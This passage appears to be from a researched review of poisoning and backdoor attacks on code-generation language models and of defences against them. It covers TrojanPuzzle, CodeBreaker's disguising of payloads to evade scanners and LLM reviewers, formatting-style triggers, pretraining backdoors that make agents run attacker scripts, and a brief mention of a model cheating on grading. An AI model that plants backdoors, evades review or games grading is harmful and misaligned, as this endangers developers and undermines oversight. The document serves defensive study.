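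Both methods also performed poorly in later studies. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested them on three somewhat newer models and a harder kind of poison, in which insecure code replaces secure code and no special trigger marks the example. With a fifth of the training data poisoned, spectral signatures caught at most a quarter of the bad examples. On clean data, spectral signatures still flagged 10% of examples, and one version of activation clustering flagged 61%. Semgrep, a static analyser that needs no model, did better than both. With 60 poisoned examples in the data, it found 35 but also raised 80 false alarms. Improta's data set had only about 1,200 examples, so these rates may not hold for a real training set.

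*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) also found spectral signatures ineffective when the share of poisoned data was extremely low. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) suggests this may be partly because ordinary differences between pieces of code are large enough to hide the trace that poisoning leaves. With one of its two models, the poisoned examples that the method missed were longer and more complex on average than those it caught.

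Schuster and colleagues had more success with fine-pruning, which is meant to repair the model instead of finding the poison. In their test, they removed the least active 80% of units in the model's last layer, then trained the model further on a small set of trusted files. In GPT-2, this cut the payload's share of top suggestions to below 4% in every attack. In Pythia, SSLv3 was still the top suggestion in about a third of the victims' files.

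Fine-pruning also reduced the models' general accuracy, by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points for GPT-2 and 4 to 7 for Pythia. This was usually a larger drop than the attack itself had caused. The researchers considered the loss too great for a code completion tool, and their abstract describes existing defences as "largely ineffective". That seems too harsh for the GPT-2 result, since a tool's maker with good reason to suspect poisoning might well accept the loss.

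A maker can also wait for a bad completion and trace it back to its source. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, did this for ten attacks, including a version of the 2020 one. Their system takes a malicious completion that a user has reported, retrieves the 500 training files most similar to it, and uses a language model to identify which of them contain the same unsafe logic. For the 2020 attack, it missed about 1% of the poisoned files. In one of the three test cases, it wrongly flagged 40 of 80,000 clean files, or 0.05%. Removing the files it traced cut the attack success rate to 3% or less. The method is far more precise than the early detectors because it starts from a known bad completion, but somebody has to recognise the flaw and report it first.

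### Small models and visible poison

The experiment could not show whether much larger models, trained on far more code, would be as easy to poison. Schuster and colleagues' attacks used between 800 and 6,000 files, and a bigger training set might have required many more. In their version of the attack, Gao and colleagues used only 20 poisoned files and 80,000 clean ones, but they were fine-tuning CodeGen, which is a much smaller job than training a model from scratch. Later experiments on large models address the question more directly.

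Every poisoned file contained the insecure option as ordinary code, so a maker who searched for ECB or SSLv3 would have found it. Gao and colleagues note that standard scanning could often detect such early attacks, and later attackers worked on hiding the payload.

The researchers put the poison directly into their own training sets rather than attacking a live product, so they did not have to get it past a company's selection and filtering. They also picked victims with distinctive signatures and, for convenience, tested the attack on the same files from which they had learned those signatures. A real attack would depend on the victim's future files resembling the old ones. This is plausible when the signature is a copyright notice or a module that every file imports, and a manual check with new files did produce the payload. But many repositories have no such marker. In about half of those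 the researchers examined, three signatures covered less than half of the files when comments were excluded, as they have to be for Pythia.

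## Poison that scanners miss: TrojanPuzzle, CodeBreaker and coding style

The maker of a coding assistant can scan for insecure code in the training data before training and in the model's suggestions before a developer sees them. Either scan could catch the 2020 poison. Three later experiments evaded more of this defence. TrojanPuzzle hid the payload from scans of the training data, CodeBreaker disguised it in both the training data and the suggestions, and Poison with Style gave the developer a finished model, so the developer had no training data to scan.

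### A payload with a piece missing

Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Covertly Poisoning Code-Suggestion Models*, first ran the static analyser Semgrep on a version of the 2020 attack, and one rule found every poisoned file. They then moved the poison into docstrings, the blocks of descriptive text that Python programmers add to their code. Python does not run docstrings and static analysers usually skip them, but a language model learns from them like any other text. The researchers called this attack Covert. They put the whole file into the docstring because a model that saw only the payload there would learn to suggest it only in docstrings.

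A defender who knows the dangerous line can still search for it everywhere, including in comments. TrojanPuzzle gets around this by leaving out part of the line. Suppose the payload needs a word that most files of the relevant kind already contain near the top, in the line that loads a library. The attacker makes many copies of a poisoned file and, in each one, replaces that word in both the library line and the payload with the same random word, such as "apple" in one copy and "river" in another. No copy contains the real word, so none contains the dangerous line. To predict these files well, the model has to learn to copy the word from the library line into the later one. When a developer's file contains the real word, the model can complete the payload by copying it.

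This works only if the victim's code contains a suitable word. For three of the four flaws that Aghakhani and colleagues tested, 88% to 98% of relevant files had one, but for SQL injection only 37% did.

The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of CodeGen, the model family that Oh and colleagues also used, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They counted a prompt as a success if the exact payload appeared in at least one of the model's first 10 or 50 suggestions. The table gives averages over the four flaws and over one, two and three passes through the data.

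| Attack | 350 million parameters, 10 suggestions | 350 million parameters, 50 suggestions | 2.7 billion parameters, 10 suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload in ordinary code | 41.9% | 56.9% | 35.4% |
| Covert | 41.3% | 54.6% | 34.6% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 38.5% | 18.5% |

Before the attack, the smaller model produced the flaws in at least one of ten suggestions for about 4% of prompts on average. The poison clearly had an effect, but a developer who sees one suggestion at a time faces a lower risk, because these figures count a flaw in any of the ten.

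More training weakened TrojanPuzzle. In a test of path traversal, a flaw that lets outsiders open files beyond the intended folder, its success rate fell from 52.5% after two training passes to 17.5% after ten. Adding clean data made little difference. With the same 160 poisoned files among 160,000, the average success rate was still 20%, an early hint that the number of poisoned files may matter more than their share.

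The poison did not make the models worse at predicting ordinary code, but the smaller poisoned models did worse on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. After three passes over the fine-tuning data, they solved 14.6% of the problems within 50 tries, compared with 17.7% for a model fine-tuned only on clean files. The larger model showed no loss.

A model's maker can stop both Covert and TrojanPuzzle by removing comments and docstrings before training, although this text helps models connect English descriptions to code. A scanner in the editor can also catch the flaw, because the finished suggestion contains the complete payload. Aghakhani and colleagues did not test this, but they argued that an attacker could choose a payload that no scanner treats as a flaw, such as code that favours one cloud company's products.

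### A general rule for the missing piece

TrojanPuzzle requires the payload to share a word with the victim's code. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, removed this requirement and gave a formal account that covers both the 2020 attack and TrojanPuzzle. In their account, an attack consists of a trigger that appears in the victim's prompt and, optionally, a map M that turns one token into another. The attacker picks a token t₀ from the trigger and a token t₁ from the payload, then chooses a map for which

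M(t₀) = t₁

In each poisoned file, a random token t replaces t₀, and M(t) replaces t₁. The files never contain the real pair, but a model that has learned the mapping M from other pairs can produce t₁ when given t₀.

The 2020 attack has a trigger and no map. TrojanPuzzle uses the simplest map, M(t) = t, which copies the token unchanged. Rubel and colleagues added a map based on embeddings, the long lists of numbers with which a model represents tokens. If φ(t) is the embedding of t, their map is

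M(t) = the token whose embedding is closest to φ(t) + d, where d = φ(t₁) − φ(t₀)

The map moves every token by the same amount in the same direction. The trigger and payload no longer need to share a word, so the attacker can choose a phrase that targets a particular group of developers. The researchers used a licence notice that appeared in 0.13% of files.

They poisoned 2% of the training data and tested this on CodeGen models with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters. With the trigger present, up to 77% of suggestions contained the path traversal payload and up to 69% contained the weak encryption mode from the 2020 experiment. For two of the six flaws, the rate never rose above about 1%. The encryption attack worked on the two smaller models, but on the largest the payload appeared in 13% of suggestions with the trigger and 12% without it.

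Semgrep missed nearly all the disguised files. When the payloads were undisguised, it flagged between 1,120 and 2,810 files for each of seven flaws. When they were disguised, it flagged no files for five of the flaws and 80 for each of the other two, and those matches came from unrelated code already in the files. General quality barely changed.

Rubel and colleagues also tried to let the attacker choose the payload after training. In this variant, numbers in the trigger point to words elsewhere in the prompt, and the model builds its suggestion from those words. This would partly overcome the inflexibility that Ryu and colleagues see in poisoning, but the attack required 10% poisoned data and the ability to write to the victim's files. It worked well only when the model had to choose among three to five words.

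### Rewriting the payload

A map hides the payload only during training. The model still writes the standard insecure line when a developer uses it, so an ordinary scanner can catch that line. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with CodeBreaker, which rewrites the payload to keep the same flaw in a form unfamiliar to scanners.

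The researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to rewrite insecure code without changing how it behaved. They ran three static analysers on each version, kept the versions that passed the most analysers with the fewest changes, and sent those back for another round. Three or four rounds usually produced ten versions that passed all three analysers. A further stage disguised the code more heavily to get it past language models acting as reviewers.

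The disguises also worked against tools that were not used in the rewriting. Across 15 types of flaw, CodeQL missed between 62% and 100% of the rewritten versions. GPT-4 missed between 40% and 100% of the heavily disguised versions, depending on the flaw. In a separate test of 30 flaws disguised to evade GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 missed 29 and Google's Gemini Advanced missed 25.

Heavy disguise can itself look suspicious. In three of the 30 cases, GPT-4 no longer detected the original flaw but flagged an operation used in the disguise. But it also flagged one such operation in all 20 harmless examples that Yan and colleagues tried, and another in 13 of 20. A maker who removed every file with these operations would lose a lot of legitimate code.

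The researchers ran the poisoning test on the smaller CodeGen model, again with 160 poisoned files out of 80,000. The payload allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in the browsers of people who visit a web page. With a comment as the trigger, one pass of training produced the following results.

| Payload | Suggestions containing it, out of 400 | Still there after scanning by static analysers or GPT-4 |
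|---|---|---|
| Undisguised, in ordinary code | 154 | 0 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 14 | 0 |
| CodeBreaker, disguised against static analysers | 178 | 178 from static analysers |
| CodeBreaker, disguised against GPT-4 | 185 | 185 from both |

Without the trigger, the two disguised payloads appeared only once or twice in 400 suggestions. Triggers made of ordinary code were less precise. Even when they were absent, a disguised payload appeared in 31 to 80 of 400 suggestions, though further training reduced this to between 10 and 15. Yan and colleagues found no loss of quality on HumanEval or in the prediction of ordinary code.

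They also asked ten programmers to use the poisoned model. All ten, including six with security experience, left malicious code in their programs, sometimes after minor edits. The group is tiny, but the result agrees with what Oh and colleagues found with undisguised payloads.

These pass rates apply to the scanners and models of 2024. Current language models would probably recognise more of the disguised code, but an attacker could also use them to write better disguises.

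### Poison without a trigger

A filter could look for signs of poisoning other than the flaw itself, such as repeated phrases or unusual internal representations. Triggerless poisoning removes many of these signs. In the version Improta tested, each training example pairs an English description of a task with code, and the attacker changes only the code. The model then learns to write flawed code for similar requests. The type of task is still a trigger in a broad sense, but the attacker adds no word or phrase that a detector could find.

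The next table compares Improta's results for Semgrep and spectral signatures on CodeT5+, the model on which spectral signatures did best. "Caught" is the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged, and "correct" is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned.

| Share of data poisoned | Spectral signatures: caught | Spectral signatures: correct | Semgrep: caught | Semgrep: correct |
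|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 14% | 58% | 30% |
| 10% | 21% | 21% | 61% | 54% |
| 15% | 25% | 42% | 61% | 68% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% | 62% | 80% |

The results of activation clustering changed with the model and the settings, and usually fewer than half of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

Semgrep caught about 60% of the poison at every poisoning level. A larger share of its flags were correct at higher levels only because there was more poison to find, and real attacks may use far less than 5%. On clean data, it wrongly flagged 91 of 1,200 examples, or 7.6%. Applied to 80,000 files with 160 poisoned, these rates would mean about 93 correct flags and 6,000 false alarms. A large company might discard every flagged file, since it would lose less than 8% of its data, but about 67 poisoned files would remain. CodeBreaker's rewriting would presumably let many more poisoned files through.

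Detecting poisoned code is generally difficult because code that looks suspicious in one context may be legitimate in another, according to *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025).

Rubel and colleagues had better results with spectral signatures, perhaps because their poisoned files shared a trigger and were often near-copies of one another. Discarding the most suspicious 2% of the training data removed 56% to 66% of the poison in their map-based attacks. That would still leave a little under 1% of the data poisoned, and the copying attack had worked almost as well at 1% as at 2%. Discarding about 3% removed four-fifths of the poison, which might be enough to weaken some attacks.

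Repairing the model worked better than finding the poison. Rubel and colleagues applied fine-pruning, the repair method from the 2020 experiment. In one path traversal attack, the payload's share of suggestions fell from 64% to 7%, no higher than without the trigger. Only one attack partly survived. However, the repair used 3 GB of clean code, about as much as the original fine-tuning.

Aghakhani and colleagues had less success with a smaller set of 10,000 clean files, which reduced TrojanPuzzle's success rate in the path traversal test from 55% to 25%. When they hid ten poisoned files in that set, three passes of training did not reduce the rate. Fine-pruning therefore depends on a large supply of trusted code, which a maker whose training data has been poisoned does not have.

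### Formatting as the trigger

All the attacks so far work through training data that someone else collects. Poison with Style (Tran et al., ICML 2026) is a model poisoning attack, in which the attacker fine-tunes a model whose weights are public and offers the altered copy for download.

The trigger is the formatting of the developer's code. Many programmers use formatters, which automatically apply a fixed style of spacing, indentation and line breaks. Of the leading Python projects that Tran and colleagues examined, 68% required contributors to follow such a style. An attacker can often tell from a developer's public code which style they use. The developer then supplies the trigger with every prompt, so the attacker doesn't need to alter it.

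Using formatting as the trigger also leaves the program working as before. Other triggers in code commonly have the problem that automated tools may filter out a program if the trigger breaks it or changes its behaviour, as *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) explains.

Tran and colleagues express the attacker's goal as choosing an altered model m̂ that maximises

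Pr[d(m̂(P)) = 1, given that c has style s] + Pr[d(m̂(P)) = 0, given that c does not have style s]

P is the prompt, c is the developer's code within it, and s is the trigger style. The detector d returns 1 if the completion contains the chosen type of flaw and 0 otherwise. The first probability rewards flawed code when the style is present, and the second rewards code without the flaw when the style is absent.

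The highest possible score is 2. A model that always or never writes flawed code scores 1, so a model can score well above 1 only by distinguishing between the styles. For improper input validation (CWE-20), the unaltered Qwen2.5-Coder model scored about 1.00 on the researchers' test set (0.019 + 0.984), and the poisoned version scored 1.92 (0.949 + 0.968).

### Two rounds of fine-tuning

Formatting has little effect on ordinary models, so the first round of training teaches the model to recognise it. The researchers took about 100,000 real Python files, divided them among five common styles and removed one function from each file. The model learned to identify the style and write the missing function in it.

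In the second round, the researchers added the flaw, using between 13,638 and 32,706 examples for each type of flaw, with equal numbers of insecure and secure completions. They paired the examples so that code in the trigger style led to an insecure function and a version without the style led to a secure one. In both rounds, the model first wrote a short note about the style, which the developer would not see, and then the code.

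Combining the two rounds failed in a test on a smaller model, as the resulting model behaved almost exactly like the original. Skipping the first round had a smaller effect, reducing the success rate for CWE-20 on real code from 90.9% to 87.7%, although the rate for SQL injection fell from 35.3% to 21.1%.

Tran and colleagues poisoned three main models: Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and a DeepSeek model (14 billion). The trigger was the style produced by Yapf, a Python formatter. Each table cell gives the percentage of completions with the flaw, first with the trigger and then without it.

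| Type of flaw | Qwen, generated test code | Qwen, real code | Llama, generated test code | DeepSeek, generated test code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 94.9 / 3.2 | 90.9 / 5.8 | 95.4 / 4.0 | 82.5 / 9.1 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 87.6 / 12.8 | 64.8 / 5.4 | 89.8 / 13.1 | 75.8 / 9.5 |
| OS command injection (CWE-78) | 93.0 / 24.4 | 80.9 / 3.6 | 89.7 / 22.6 | 68.9 / 33.7 |
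| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 94.1 / 17.7 | 95.2 / 9.5 | 93.1 / 14.3 | 67.8 / 13.6 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 67.2 / 25.3 | 35.3 / 1.1 | 71.7 / 18.0 | 27.5 / 13.8 |

The headline 95% figure is for CWE-20 on test code that the researchers generated in the same way as the training examples. On real code, which is a harder test, the results for Qwen ranged from 35% to 95%. Even the lowest of these was a large increase over the unaltered Qwen model, which produced these flaws in at most 4.2% of completions for the same formatted real code.

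The model sometimes inserted flaws where they did not belong, which a developer might well notice. On 1,000 real files in the trigger style, chosen at random and not for any connection with web pages, 83% of completions contained cross-site scripting flaws.

Yapf was the most distinctive of the five styles, and the other four made worse triggers. When any of those four was present, the model still produced CWE-20 flaws in at least 88% of completions. But for OS command injection, about half of the completions were flawed even on unformatted code. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a style that many developers use and one that the model can easily recognise.

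Tran and colleagues report a loss of under 6% on ordinary benchmarks. That holds for the average on HumanEval, where the original Qwen model solved 85.4% of the problems and the five poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. Losses were larger on average on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, ranging from 6.1 to 9.8 percentage points. Tran and colleagues compared the poisoned models with the original model, not with a harmless fine-tuned copy, so some of the loss may come from fine-tuning in general.

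### Defending against a downloaded model

Telling the poisoned model to write secure code made almost no difference. Other defences did slightly better in tests on a smaller Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning it on about 8,000 secure scripts left the CWE-20 success rate at 98% and reduced the rate for SQL injection from 72% to 60%. With BEEAR, a method designed to remove planted behaviour from language models, the rates were 93% and 58%. Tran and colleagues say the success rate under BEEAR was above 80% for every flaw, but their figure for SQL injection contradicts this.

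Fine-tuning on secure code in all five styles lowered the CWE-20 rate from 97.6% to 88.6% when the trigger was present, but raised it from 2.8% to 20.5% when the trigger was absent. The defence made the flaw less dependent on the trigger, so it also reached developers whose code didn't contain the trigger.

Scanning the suggestions is more promising. The researchers counted a completion as successful only if CodeQL found the flaw, so a developer who ran CodeQL with the same rules would catch every successful payload. A weaker scanner might give false reassurance. Meta's CodeShield found about three-quarters of the OS command injection flaws and none of the flaws in three other categories. An attacker could also try to make the model suggest CodeBreaker's disguised payloads, a combination that neither team tested.

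A user could also test the model itself by giving it the same unfinished code in several formatting styles and comparing how often the completions are flawed. With rates as far apart as 91% and 6%, a few dozen prompts should reveal the difference, but the user would have to suspect that formatting triggers the flaws and include the right style in the test.

CodeScan, the method in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), tries to recover the vulnerable code from a model's outputs, so it does not depend on guessing the trigger. It relies on the fact that the 2020 attack, Covert, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker each push a model towards one specific piece of vulnerable code. Poison with Style may be harder to find this way because it teaches the model a category of flaws instead of a single line.

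### What each attacker needs

Publishing poisoned files is cheap. Rubel and colleagues cite a price of about $2 for a fake GitHub star, so the 600 stars that might get a repository collected as training data would cost about $1,200. Some public collections of training code have no minimum number of stars. Getting the files through a model maker's selection and cleaning is harder, and these experiments, like the one in 2020, did not attempt it.

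Removing near-duplicates is an obvious cleaning step, since Aghakhani and colleagues made their 160 files from 16 copies each of ten originals. Rubel and colleagues found that some attacks can survive this when the poison is built from more varied files. Four of six attacks built this way still placed the payload in 46% to 64% of suggestions. Ryu and colleagues call poisoning "very vulnerable to data-cleansing", which is fair for undisguised payloads but too strong for CodeBreaker or for poison built from varied files.

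The attackers also need different knowledge of their victims. The original TrojanPuzzle needed special text in the victim's prompt, which an attacker would have had to put there. The revised version, whose results appear above, uses words already in the code. The embedding-based map needs a phrase common in the victims' files, such as a company name, and approximate knowledge of the model's embeddings, which an attacker can get from a similar public model. In the tests, the map also needed about 8,400 poison files, compared with 160.

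Poison with Style requires no access to a maker's data or to the victim's prompt. The attacker needs enough computing power to fine-tune a large model and must persuade people to download the altered copy. If a company built an internal assistant on that copy, every developer there who used the trigger style would receive the flawed suggestions.

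## How much poisoned data a large model needs

Most of the experiments so far poisoned fairly small training sets. Commercial models learn from trillions of tokens, and researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of them. If so, large models would be much harder to poison, because makers usually train them on more data. A common rule is 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. Earlier work had poisoned 0.1% of the data in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. At about 1,700 tokens per document, that is roughly 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger.

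Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise both the smaller and the larger models they tested. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, among others.

### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

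The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which comes directly from the training loss:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 50 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. For each model, the researchers took 300 ordinary passages, had the model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They judged that a rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. The table gives the results for 250 poisoned documents. The rises were read from a chart published by Anthropic.

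| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 400 to 500 |

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents. The two largest models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest needed roughly 150 to 250, so larger models may learn the behaviour from slightly fewer examples. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller sizes made little difference.

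Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though the poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

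A fixed number of poisoned documents is plausible when the trigger is rare, because clean documents that never contain the trigger give the model no reason to unlearn the response to it, however many there are. Clean data can, however, counteract attacks that teach a model to write flawed code. In the 2020 encryption attack, for example, every clean file that chose a safe mode trained the model against the unsafe one. The poisoned share of the data may therefore matter more when the trigger is common. The TrojanPuzzle test with extra clean data does not settle this, because it only doubled the data, a small change compared with the range that Souly and colleagues tested.

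However, the percentage of poisoned data seems to have mattered in one fine-tuning attack. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as twice as many of each.

### From gibberish to commands

The main experiment taught models to produce gibberish rather than flawed code, partly because the researchers could measure gibberish straight after pretraining. A model usually needs fine-tuning before it can be tested for writing vulnerable code. The experiment stopped after pretraining, but makers of commercial models then train them to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools, any of which might weaken a planted behaviour. In the language-switching test, further training on clean data did slowly weaken it. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for planting flaws in code,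 which earlier studies found harder to do.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and a fuller training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. This included fine-tuning on instructions and tool use, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite the script even after the model's release.

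One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Developers at that company would supply this trigger themselves during normal work.

The researchers also compared two kinds of poisoned document. One kind imitated conversations in which an agent saw the trigger and ran the command. The other was ordinary-looking technical writing, such as forum answers and manual pages, that stated the connection between the trigger and the command as fact. The technical documents worked much better. With the path trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.7% after training on them and 3.2% after training on the imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training can overwrite a habit of response more easily than a belief about what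 a situation requires.

The next table shows the final success rates for the factual documents, which made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. An attack counted as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries at the same prompt.

| Parameters | Path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

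Clean training did not remove the behaviour. The path trigger's success rate on the largest model was 92.0% after the first stage of the second phase and 92.7% at the end. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

Counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 tries succeeds is reasonable when an attacker gets many chances, but it makes the behaviour look more reliable than it is. If every prompt were equally susceptible and the tries were independent, a success rate of 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per try, and 10.5% to about 0.35%.

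The attack also needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. The full dose of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 20.0% in a matching run at the full dose. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents. Roughly the same amount of poisoned text therefore reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment but only occasionally produced a command in Hu and colleagues'. The 2,500-document result comes from a single training run, and the trigger worked even less often with 50,000 documents, on 0.8% of prompts, so the exact figures are unreliable.

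An attacker with access to a later stage of training has an easier task. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned coding agents to issue an attacker's chosen tool call whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt.

Neither team poisoned a model to add subtle flaws suited to the code it is editing. A model cannot do this by reproducing a memorised string, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether such a behaviour would survive training on clean data as well.

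### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make an attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b, on poisoned examples. These examples had little effect alone but changed the models once the researchers mixed in similar clean ones.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Each request came from a user called Michael. The answers contained only numbers, but models that start from the same weights can pass on traits through such data. The researchers then fine-tuned the original Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these answers. It never replied in German to ordinary questions, even those that mentioned Michael. When the researchers added 100,000 number lists to the training data, written by the unaltered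 model for users with other names or none, the fine-tuned model replied in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael. It still answered everyone else in English.

The extra training steps do not explain the change, because training on the poisoned lists alone for just as long had no effect. Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name always appear together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. It attributes German mostly to the task, which is the larger feature, and an ordinary question does not contain the task. Clean examples show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their model, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

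L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constant a describes how hard it is for training to attribute the trait to the task, and c describes how hard it is to attribute the trait to the trigger. The researchers use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values. With these, 5,000 poisoned examples give L ≈ 0.03 alone and L ≈ 0.76 with 100,000 matching clean examples. These results are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but they are weak support for the theory because the researchers picked the constants to illustrate it.

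Clean data also strengthened the effect of visible poison. On their own, 600 examples with outdated bird names had little effect on Qwen3-8B, but when 20,000 modern bird names were added, 71.9% of its answers to Michael sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. Another experiment used examples of a model cheating on the grading of its work, under an instruction that encouraged cheating. When clean examples made up most of a training set of the same size, harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under that instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

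In the German experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the effect. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, larger models or insecure code.

Their result still suggests that the model maker's own clean code might sometimes provide the contrasting secure examples that attackers had to write for the targeted 2020 attack and Poison with Style. More generally, a batch of data that passes screening and a test run on its own can change a model's behaviour when the maker combines it with other data.

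### Teaching a model by voting

Users can also influence training by rating a model's answers. Many services let users mark an answer as good or bad, and some makers use these votes to update the model. Users cannot write the answers they vote on, so this seems safer than collecting public code. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this restriction.

The attacker asks the model to choose at random between two answers, one secure and one insecure, and then votes for the insecure one. Both answers have to be reasonably likely, because the attacker cannot reward an answer the model never gives, and rewarding one it always gives changes its behavior little. Adding an ordinary coding question to the request helps the trained behavior carry over to other users who ask similar questions.

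The main training method in the study, called KTO, compares the updated model with the original:

r(x, y) = log [p_updated(y | x) / p_original(y | x)]

Training on user votes makes a model more likely to give answers that users liked and less likely to give answers they disliked. If enough votes favour insecure code, the model becomes more likely to write it.

Hillel and colleagues simulated this with 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them poisoned. The payload was Python code that contacts a cryptocurrency exchange without checking the server's certificate, so an attacker on the network could pose as the exchange. After training, a model with 7 billion parameters preferred the insecure version in 53% of two-option questions and wrote it in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. The 53% is barely above the 50% expected from random guessing, but the 60% is more worrying because Python's usual library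 checks certificates unless the programmer turns the check off.

The number of poisoned votes again mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 poisoned votes to 10,000 clean ones raised the rate of false answers from 34% to 73%. That test used questions with two answer options. In answers to open-ended questions, false facts rarely appeared without much more poison. Hillel and colleagues suggest that insecure code is easier to teach than false facts because the model can already write it.

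The training method also made a large difference. In a two-option test about an invented animal, KTO raised the rate of false answers from 5% to as much as 65%. With DPO, another common method, the increase was only about 11%. These figures suggest that DPO was much less vulnerable, although Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable. They did not test the insecure code with DPO or attack a commercial service, which might filter suspicious votes.

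According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), from 24 April the company would train models on prompts, outputs and code from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* also lists user feedback among this data. Data from Business and Enterprise customers is excluded, but those customers could still receive suggestions from a model trained on other users' data.

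Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, updates its models much faster. It has said that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its autocompletion model and collect user reactions for the next training step, and that it produces a new version of its agent model, Composer, every five hours.

So wide use also gives more people a chance to poison the model. An attacker could open many accounts and spread the votes among them. Frequent updates leave less time to inspect the data but let the maker correct a bad model sooner. None of these sources shows that anyone has manipulated Copilot or Cursor in this way.

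### Evidence from deployed models

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone planting a triggered flaw in a commercial coding model through its training data. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because outsiders cannot inspect most commercial training data and would have to guess the trigger to find the flaw by testing.

In the closest known case, a user asked ChatGPT in November 2024 for a program to buy cryptocurrency and lost about $2,500 after running it. The program sent the user's wallet key to a fraudulent online service. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scammers had spread documentation for the service across GitHub and other sites that developers trust. They may have intended it for human readers, but ChatGPT still repeated the service's address.

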